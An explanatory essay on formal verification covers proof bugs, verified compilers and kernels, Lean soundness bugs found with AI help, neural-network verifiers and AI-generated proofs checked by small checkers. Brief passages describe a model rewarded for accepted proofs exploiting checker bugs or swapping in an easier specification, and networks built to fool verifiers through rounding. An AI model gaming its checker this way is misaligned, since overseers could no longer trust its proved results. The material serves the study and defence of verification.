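Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* mentions a long debate about whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The proof is valid for integers of unlimited size, but one of its steps is false for 32-bit integers. A programmer can add a precondition that the list has at most 2³⁰ items, about a billion, so that low + high always fits. Or they can compute the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which never produces a number larger than high.

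Bloch also suggested a repair for C that adds the two numbers first and then treats the sum as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. In 2008 a reader pointed out that the C standard does not define the result when that addition overflows. The repair might have worked with every compiler Bloch knew, but the language did not guarantee it.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. For a proof of binary search, this base has at least five layers.

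| Layer | What must be right | How binary search could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The statement is the one people want | It omits the condition on "absent", so a program that always returns "absent" satisfies it |
| Machine model | The mathematics matches the language and its numbers | It treats 32-bit integers as unlimited |
| Compiler and runtime | The machine code does what the program text means | The compiler turns ≤ into <, and the search skips a range with one item left |
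| Hardware | The processor and memory work as designed | A faulty memory chip changes an item during the search |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts the false claim about 32-bit midpoints |

Builders can remove a layer from the trusted base by proving that the layer or its output is correct. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. The seL4 kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls access to the machine. For some configurations, its developers proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so they no longer need to trust the compiler.

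Such proofs have taken a lot of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. The verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, for roughly 10,000 lines of code. The essay describes a future in which users of a verified compiler need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. They would still have to trust the hardware.

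### All inputs or the usual inputs

An error rate describes a program's performance over a distribution of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that meets the precondition. Bloch writes that lists of a billion items were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book. The program's error rate in use was therefore probably zero. By 2006 such lists were common at Google. No test on the lists of the 1980s would have revealed the problem, but trying to prove the program correct for 32-bit integers would have, without anyone building a long list.

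Engineers who run a program on its real machine also test the compiler, the processor and any other layer it depends on, even those nobody thought to list. A proof covers only what its author described, so Bloch concluded that programmers must also test programs they have proved correct.

If the inputs change slightly, an error rate usually changes only slightly too, and engineers can sometimes limit the change, as in the example of the foggy airport. But a single false assumption can remove a proof's guarantee for some or all inputs, and the proof doesn't show how likely that is.

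### The probability that a program is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, express this remaining doubt as the probability that a program is imperfect. They call a program perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. A valid proof is evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. They treat the program as a random draw from all those that the same development and checking process might have produced, so the probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that contain a fault.

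Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it is perfect, so its target was to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

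Pr[system fails on a demand] ≤ Pr[A fails] × Pr[B is imperfect]

Multiplying A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect is justified because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Given the two probabilities, a failure of A on one demand provides no information about whether B is perfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. Multiplying the error rates of two runway detectors would be wrong, because an image that defeats one is probably hard for the other too.

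Engineers do not know the two probabilities exactly, though, and their beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may start to wonder whether they have misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, take up this dependence between beliefs, which the simple product leaves unsolved. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term C for causes that affect both channels:

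Pr[system fails on a demand] ≤ C + Pr[A fails] × Pr[B is imperfect]

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which doubles the bound in the example to two in 100,000. If the other two probabilities both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, a better proof of B hardly lowers the total, which depends on whether the engineers understood the requirements.

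The hardest number to justify is the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible after thorough verification, but they admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The track records of verified systems provide some evidence.

### Where verified systems have failed

Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some were in CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the source text, which had no proof at the time. Another CompCert bug came from its machine model, which set no limit on the size of a number in one PowerPC instruction. But they found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, where all the other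 compilers had bugs. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested that never produced wrong code.

The developers of seL4 report a similar pattern. They know of no functional error in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. In that time they have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including boot code and code that depends on assumptions about the compiler or the hardware. This is the developers' own account, but the kernel has been in continuous use for more than a decade, and they run hundreds of tests on every change.

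A verified system that runs on several computers depends on more unverified components than one that runs on a single computer. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other programs, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols.

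Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* lists 13 issues that Nadim Kobeissi found in cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. Nine were outside the verified part, including an inconsistency in byte order between processors that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. One was a false statement that 12-bit values fit into a one-bit range, which went uncaught because the developers' tools had not fully checked that module.

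Symbolic Software's account of the dispute, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), quotes CE Labs as replying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The reply is compatible with all 13 findings if "verified code" means only code with a complete proof of the right statement, but users who see "verified" on a library may not read it so narrowly.

A similar difference appeared in SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 kinds of machine instruction in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51. The other 11 had five kinds of problem:

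| Problem | Instructions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No theorem | LUI, AUIPC, LD | 3 |
| Unfinished proof | LB, LBU | 2 |
| Unfinished proof of a wrong specification | LH, LHU, LW, LWU | 4 |
| Contradictory assumptions | SLTI | 1 |
| Assumption that excludes valid inputs | JALR | 1 |

Because of a copying mistake, the theorem for SLTI assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepted a theorem that applied to no case. Once the reviewers corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove, and the instruction turned out to be correct.

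SP1's implementation of the JALR instruction, however, had a real error. JALR should jump to the address obtained by adding two numbers and setting the last bit of the sum to zero, but SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, which excluded every input for which the missing step matters. A standard test suite exposed the error, and Succinct fixed it in the next release. The error could not make SP1 accept a false result, but it caused a crash on some valid programs.

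The decompressor also depends on unverified software. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified implementation of zlib by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzing uncovered a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for its data. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, so the theorem about compression did not cover it.

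Such faults can go unnoticed in ordinary compilers for years. Safe Rust, a restricted form of the Rust language, is supposed to prevent programs from using memory they have already released. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that does this anyway. The bug had been in the compiler for more than seven years when Anthropic's model found it while trying to prove that safe Rust provides this protection.

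### Bugs in the proof checkers

A proof assistant usually leaves the final check to a kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), a part of the program that its developers try to keep small. A bug in the kernel can be worse than one elsewhere in the trusted base, because a kernel that accepts a proof of one false statement can accept a proof of anything. Sozeau and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found about one critical bug of this kind a year in Coq, now called Rocq.

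In the summer of 2026, AI systems helped find several bugs within weeks that let Lean accept invalid proofs. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traced the result to a missing check in Lean's kernel. The developers had a fix one hour after receiving a short example of the bug.

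Kumar had also run the proof through nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker written in Rust. It accepted the proof too, because his copy was out of date and still had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

This was one of eight soundness bugs described in Lean's release notes from July to September 2026, with six in the kernel, one in the module system and one in the runtime. The July notes (2026) describe a kernel bug that a user found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) label that bug, the Collatz bug and two other kernel bugs as soundness bugs, and add a soundness issue in the module system. The September notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) add two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported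 all three, using internal models.

The security company Trail of Bits found another way to make Lean accept an invalid proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a very short proof of the theorem as correct. The error was in a function that cuts pieces out of strings, not in the kernel's logic. The function's behaviour when running did not match its mathematical model, and the Lean developers corrected the mismatch. The midpoint overflow came from the same kind of mismatch.

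The three bugs that Selsam reported require a deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. They matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted source, such as a model rewarded for every accepted proof.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that a second checker is worth having. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he pointed out that storing complete proofs for such checkers uses a lot of memory. He prefers an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system need not store the proofs. He added that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the assistant he created, too.

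De Moura drew the opposite lesson from the Collatz case, since the false proof had needed a different bug in each of two programs. The next month's evidence mostly supported him. Nanoda rejected both known exploits of one of Selsam's kernel bugs, and the runtime bug could not affect it because it does not use the Lean runtime. But it accepted the false proof based on the other kernel bug. Independent checkers can share mistakes, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, and still catch some errors that a single checker would miss.

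Lean now comes with four extra checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that one of them, con-leche, was the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof, so the developers also used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug. Con-leche can recheck Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

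Checked proofs still have value despite the bugs. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three over a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) nevertheless recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically for OpenAI's papers.

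### Objections from 1979 and 1988

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, use the result in their own work and find mistakes along the way. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so a machine's output of "verified" has to be taken on faith. They added that specifications of real systems are as long and complicated as the programs, and that real programs change too often for proofs to be kept up to date.

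The first argument only partly applies to machine-checked proofs, because a proof checker verifies every step, however dull the proof is. People still have to examine the checker and the statement of the theorem. Thousands of proofs rely on the same checker, so many people have a reason to look for bugs in it. The search for bugs in Lean in 2026 was a social process of the kind that De Millo and his colleagues valued, even though AI systems did much of the searching.

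Their argument about specifications has lasted better. The decompressor's central requirement fits on one line, but SP1's theorems have long lists of assumptions. The theorems were public from October 2025, yet nobody reported the contradiction in the SLTI theorem until reviewers used a language model to audit every statement. Keeping proofs up to date was also hard for a project like seL4, which had 20 lines of proof for each line of code. That should matter less if AI systems can write and repair proofs cheaply.

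The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof, he argued, concerns abstract objects, such as algorithms and idealised machines. A running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only by observation, so no proof can guarantee what a real computer will do. Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that published it that he had distorted the practice and goals of program verification.

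Fetzer's central point is correct and explains why hardware remains in the trusted base of every proof. It applies equally to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will carry a certain load, because that calculation also depends on observed properties of steel. A more detailed proof can, however, cover some of what would otherwise have to be checked by observation. Bentley's proof was about ideal integers, and a proof about 32-bit integers would have exposed the overflow. The seL4 proof extends to the machine code.

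The objection would matter more in practice if most failures came from hardware. Littlewood and Rushby think hardware failures are better understood than design faults and contribute less to unreliability. If they are right, a proof that removes the design faults leaves engineers with the smaller problem, which they already know how to measure.

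## Learned functions that have been proved correct

A trained network is also a program with a fairly simple structure, which multiplies, adds and applies a few standard functions in a fixed order. People can therefore try to prove it correct, as they can with binary search. A successful proof would count against the claim that every learned system errs somewhere.

### Checking every input

Some learned functions, like the one for the hundred coin amounts, are small enough to check on every input. Suppose a network receives two sensor readings, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and must report the larger one. A computer can run the network on all 65,536 possible inputs in seconds. If every answer is right, the network is another exception to the claim.

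Checking every input soon becomes too slow, however. With eight readings instead of two, it would take nearly 600 years at a billion inputs a second. Larger networks need an argument that covers many inputs at once.

### A network with two units

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum, z, of its inputs. Its output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

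Let x be an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of a taxiway's centre line, with negative numbers for the left. A network with two ReLUs can compute the distance from the line on either side:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method using the same network, but with a minus sign between the two terms. Suppose engineers want to prove that y is never above 6 when x is between −5 and 5.

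The simplest method is interval propagation, which replaces each number with the range of values it can take. Both x and −x lie between −5 and 5, so each ReLU outputs something from 0 to 5, and y lies between 0 and 10. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x, which means they cannot both output 5.

Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 5, so y is at most 5. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 5, so the bound is the same. Every x falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 5 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. Verifiers use this technique, called branch and bound, on large networks, splitting a case further whenever its bound is too loose.

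A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. When z is between −5 and 5, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 5)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x + 5)/2 + (−x + 5)/2 = 5

The x cancels because these bounds include each unit's dependence on the input. The bounds are usually still somewhat loose in larger networks, so the leading verifiers combine them with splitting.

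*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) divides verification methods into complete and incomplete ones. Given enough time, a complete method either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. Some complete methods use a solver that searches for an input satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic constraints. Others use mixed-integer programming, which can represent the sign of each unit as a 0-or-1 variable. Incomplete methods, such as interval propagation, calculate a range that contains every possible output but may be too wide. They therefore never prove a false property, but they sometimes fail to prove a true one.

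Complete methods can be very slow. The inputs to a network's n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. For all known methods of solving NP-complete problems, the running time grows steeply with the size of the problem in the worst case.

### Collision avoidance, then and now

When Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017, existing specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule during the search, repairs these violations one by one, and treats a unit's positive and negative cases separately only if the repairs don't produce an answer. In practice, it could ignore many of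 the units.

Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, so the ReLU inputs in each network can have up to about 10^90 combinations of signs. Each network receives five numbers that describe the two aircraft and outputs one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Because each input is a physical quantity, such as a speed, rather than a pixel, they could state such properties precisely.

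The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verifiers. The test has 186 cases, each pairing a network with a property. Verification originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 cases with a time limit of 116 seconds per case. The property was true in 139 cases and false in 47, so verification showed that the networks make errors. The 139 proofs cover only the stated properties and do not show that every advisory is the best one.

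### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from seven tools and 16 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The table gives the winner's results on some of the 2026 sets.

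| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories are sensible in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple linear formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | Predictions stay within stated bounds or rise with the input | 194 | 0 | 0 |
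| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares depend heavily on which problems the designers chose. For CIFAR-100, they left out the images that a simple method could already verify. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably fixes the sign of most units and leaves little need for splitting.

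A learned database index uses a neural network to predict where a record is stored. If a proof shows that the prediction is never more than 100 places off, the database can search the 100 places on either side and will always find the record if it exists, even when the prediction is inexact.

The taxiing controller receives camera images, and the designers of that problem had no formal description of what a camera might see. They put a second network in front of the controller to generate pictures of the taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to four numbers, but the 59 proofs cover only pictures that the second network can generate. If it cannot generate a picture of a deer, for example, the proofs do not show how the controller would respond to one.

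### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is also software and may have bugs. In the competition, a correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a verdict was worth giving only if it had more than a 94% chance of being right. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure. Another tool had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples.

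The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner. That is a good record for AI-written code, but it comes from testing, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck is sound.

Wrong verdicts can also go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, the winner proved 123. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200, and the organisers accepted them. ACT may be right, but the designers of that set had removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

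One way to find bugs in verifiers is to test them on problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Each network was trained to be wrong at chosen points and right almost everywhere else, so that a quick search would miss the errors. A verifier that reports such a network as correct must have a bug. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want tools to output a proof with every positive verdict. A small proof checker could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

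### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but most networks run on floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts 100,000,000 from itself before adding 1, the result is 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network's output can vary slightly from one machine to another.

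This is the same kind of gap that made Bentley's binary search fail. According to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), a verifier that ignores rounding gives no safety guarantee against an attacker who can choose the inputs. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect and exploit the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic. These networks could mislead every verifier tested.

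Such networks have been sabotaged, so they are not evidence that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. In the taxiway example, the proved bound is a metre below the limit, and rounding in such a small network could add far less than that. The attack matters more when a network comes from a supplier whom the user doesn't trust.

A verifier can account for every rounding step, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation. Engineers can instead use a quantised network, which avoids floating point by computing with whole numbers of limited size. They then have to make sure that those numbers cannot overflow.

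As a compromise, the competition's organisers require a counterexample to meet the conditions on the input exactly, but allow the network's output to miss the required value by up to 0.0001. A tool that submits such a borderline counterexample gets full points, and so does a tool that reports the same property as proved.

### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

General-purpose verifiers treat a network as a long list of sums and ReLUs and ignore how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use knowledge of how a network solves its task to make proofs shorter. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer and had learned to report the largest of several numbers.

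Suppose such a model receives four numbers from 0 to 63. A brute-force proof runs it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. But researchers may discover that the model gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then check that the larger number gets more weight in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and calculate the most the remaining numbers could disturb the result. This takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

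The proof gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all inputs. Unlike an error rate from testing, this bound does not depend on which inputs were sampled, but it may be well below the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge explanations of networks, since a faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound and a proof that takes less computation. The paper also lists later work that uses the method, including a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues.

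Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was a large number of small deviations that followed no pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up until the bound is weak. Their models also lacked parts that most language models have, and the task, finding the largest number, was a toy one. A program of a few lines does it without error, so nobody would need the network in practice.

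Large models are still far too big for any of these methods to verify. Dolcetti and colleagues note that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, lists poor scaling and a lack of real-world validation among the main gaps. The effort of verification is easier to accept for a network that rarely changes, because engineers have to verify each version only once.

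### Guarantees around a single image

For image networks, researchers usually prove local robustness. This property says that a network gives the same label to a particular image and to every image that differs from it only slightly. For an image x₀ and a largest allowed change ε per pixel value, it is

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x whose pixel values are all within ε of those of x₀

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness. Each proof covers more images than anyone could test. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each may change by up to 8 steps out of 255, one photograph can have as many as 10^3,780 altered versions.

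Certified accuracy is still low. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose training was designed to make such proofs easier:

| Images | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.9% | 28.4% |

By contrast, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison withstood attacks of up to 8 steps on 75.3% of CIFAR-10 images. Some of the difference comes from the limits of verifiers rather than from failures of the networks. For one network trained for changes of 2 steps, the verifier could not finish within 1,000 seconds per image on 14% of the images.

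A certificate for one image gives no guarantee for a different photograph. The engineers can verify 10,000 test images to estimate certified accuracy to within about one percentage point, but this is again a statistical estimate that holds only for images from the same distribution. The runway detector could in principle run a verifier on each new camera image, but the result may come too late for the aircraft to use.

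The allowed changes are also tiny compared with those that occur on a runway, and larger changes are harder to certify. Fog alters most of the picture, and a deer walking into view alters many pixels by a large amount. One set of problems in the competition concerns camera movement, but some of its proofs cover shifts of only a hundredth of a millimetre.

The competition's closest match to the runway detector is a simplified version of the object detector YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The property to be proved is that after any small change to the image, at least one of the network's boxes still marks the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems. Each problem starts from a picture in which the object's location and type are already known, so the proofs show that slight noise will not make the detector lose those objects. This is a much weaker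 result than showing that it finds every object in every picture.

Nobody can write that stronger property as a condition on pixel values. *Formal methods + AI*, a blog post by the software company Galois, describes the same difficulty in specifying how to tell a stop sign from a tree.

### Which reading survives

The claim that every learned system errs somewhere is false. Exhaustive checks refute it for small tasks, and the database networks satisfied every property in the competition over whole ranges of inputs. Anyone defending the claim has to limit it to tasks that have no full specification, such as obstacle detection. No proof can refute it there, but that does not make it true. The better argument for unavoidable error in those tasks is overlap, meaning that the same input can require different outputs, as with the hidden deer.

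Testing cannot show that a learned system is free of error when there are too many inputs to try. As with ordinary code, a proof can sometimes succeed where testing cannot, provided that someone can write down the property to be proved and the network is small enough.

The weakest version of the claim that learned systems unavoidably err, that training alone does not guarantee correctness, still holds. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same number of units and learned related tasks, yet some satisfied a given safety property and others violated it. The engineers needed a verifier to find out which networks satisfied it.

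## AI-written code that is accepted only with a proof

A language model that writes ordinary code can write a program that is easy to verify, along with its proof, whereas a verifier for neural networks has to work with whatever weights training produced. Builders can then use a pattern known as generate-and-check, which doesn't require them to trust the model. The model produces a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the pair.

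For the file decompressor, a person writes the round-trip requirement, then the model writes the code and a proof. If the checker finds a step in the proof that does not follow, the model receives the error message and tries again, until the checker accepts a draft or the budget runs out. The model must not be able to change the requirement, because it could otherwise substitute one that is easier to prove.

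### What a poor generator costs

Suppose that each draft passes the checker with probability p, independently of the others. Then

average number of drafts needed = 1/p

Pr[no accepted draft after n tries] = (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the model needs 100 drafts on average, and 459 drafts give it a 99% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds a tenth as often needs about ten times as many drafts. With a sound checker, the generator's error rate therefore affects how many drafts are needed but not whether the accepted program is correct. Any remaining doubt about correctness concerns the trusted base.

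Real drafts are not independent. A precise error message can improve the next draft, but if the model lacks an idea the proof needs, further tries may all fail.

### Proof-carrying code and solver logs

The idea of accepting code only with a proof is older than language models. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, which lets an operating system run a small program from an untrusted source at full speed. The source attaches a proof that the program obeys the system's safety rules, such as reading only the memory it is allowed to read. The system checks the proof once, before running the program, and does not need to know who wrote the program or the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the system rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe.

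Linux runs small programs from users inside its kernel, in a format called BPF. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker, itself proved sound, for proofs attached to these programs. Its developers compared it with the checker of BCF, another system for the same purpose, on about 64 million randomly altered proof files. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same tests exposed five bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had found. Attackers can target a checker that reads proofs from untrusted users, so proving its soundness is worth the effort.

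SAT solvers work in a similar way. A SAT solver decides whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once, a question that comes up in checking circuit designs, among other things. If they can, the solver outputs a solution, and anyone can check it by substitution. If they cannot, the solver can write a log of its reasoning. Take these four conditions:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
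4. not a or not b

Conditions 1 and 2 together imply a, and conditions 3 and 4 together imply not a. These contradict each other, so no solution exists. Every line of a real log likewise follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. Solvers choose their steps by heuristics, but a small program can check the log without knowing why the solver tried those steps.

These logs can be too long for any person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced one of about 200 terabytes, which a machine has checked. It shows that every way of splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves at least one group containing three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c².

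### Why language models changed the economics

For ordinary software, the obstacle was the cost of writing proofs. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) put the effort of writing them for the seL4 kernel at half a person-day per line of code. He wrote that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. He suggested that this is partly because users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs.

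Kleppmann predicted that language models would make verification cheap enough for mainstream use. He argued that they are well suited to writing proofs because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer proved AI-written code to unproved handwritten code. He expected that programmers would eventually look at the generated code as rarely as they now look at a compiler's machine code.

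He also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. The bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026 show that this claim was a little too strong. His warning that the specification would become the hard part has held up better. Somebody still has to decide whether the proved properties are the ones that matter.

### One loop, step by step

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German company secunet in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The software includes cryptographic functions, a client for TLS (the protocol that secures web traffic), parts of SSH (used for remote logins) and a messaging program.

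A tool called GNATprove turns each SPARK program into proof obligations, which are small logical statements that must all be true for the claim about the program to hold. For the binary search with the overflow bug, one obligation would be that low + high never exceeds the largest integer. Automatic solvers then try to prove each obligation. The agents worked in a loop:

1. The agent receives a task in plain language or a published standard, and writes tests for it.
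2. It writes the program's contracts, meaning its preconditions and postconditions, and gives each variable a type with a limited range.
3. It writes the code itself, with loop invariants and other annotations that help the solvers.
4. It compiles the code, runs the tests and runs GNATprove.
5. For each unproved obligation, it reads the error message, which often includes a counterexample, and decides what is wrong. The code may have a bug, a contract may be missing, an invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have reached its limits.
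6. It tries cheap repairs first, such as a narrower type, before giving the solvers more time. Then it returns to step 4.

A human supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. The solvers could not prove two obligations, one about the order of bytes and one about rearranging an 8-by-8 block of bits, so the agent wrote proofs of both for the proof assistant Isabelle.

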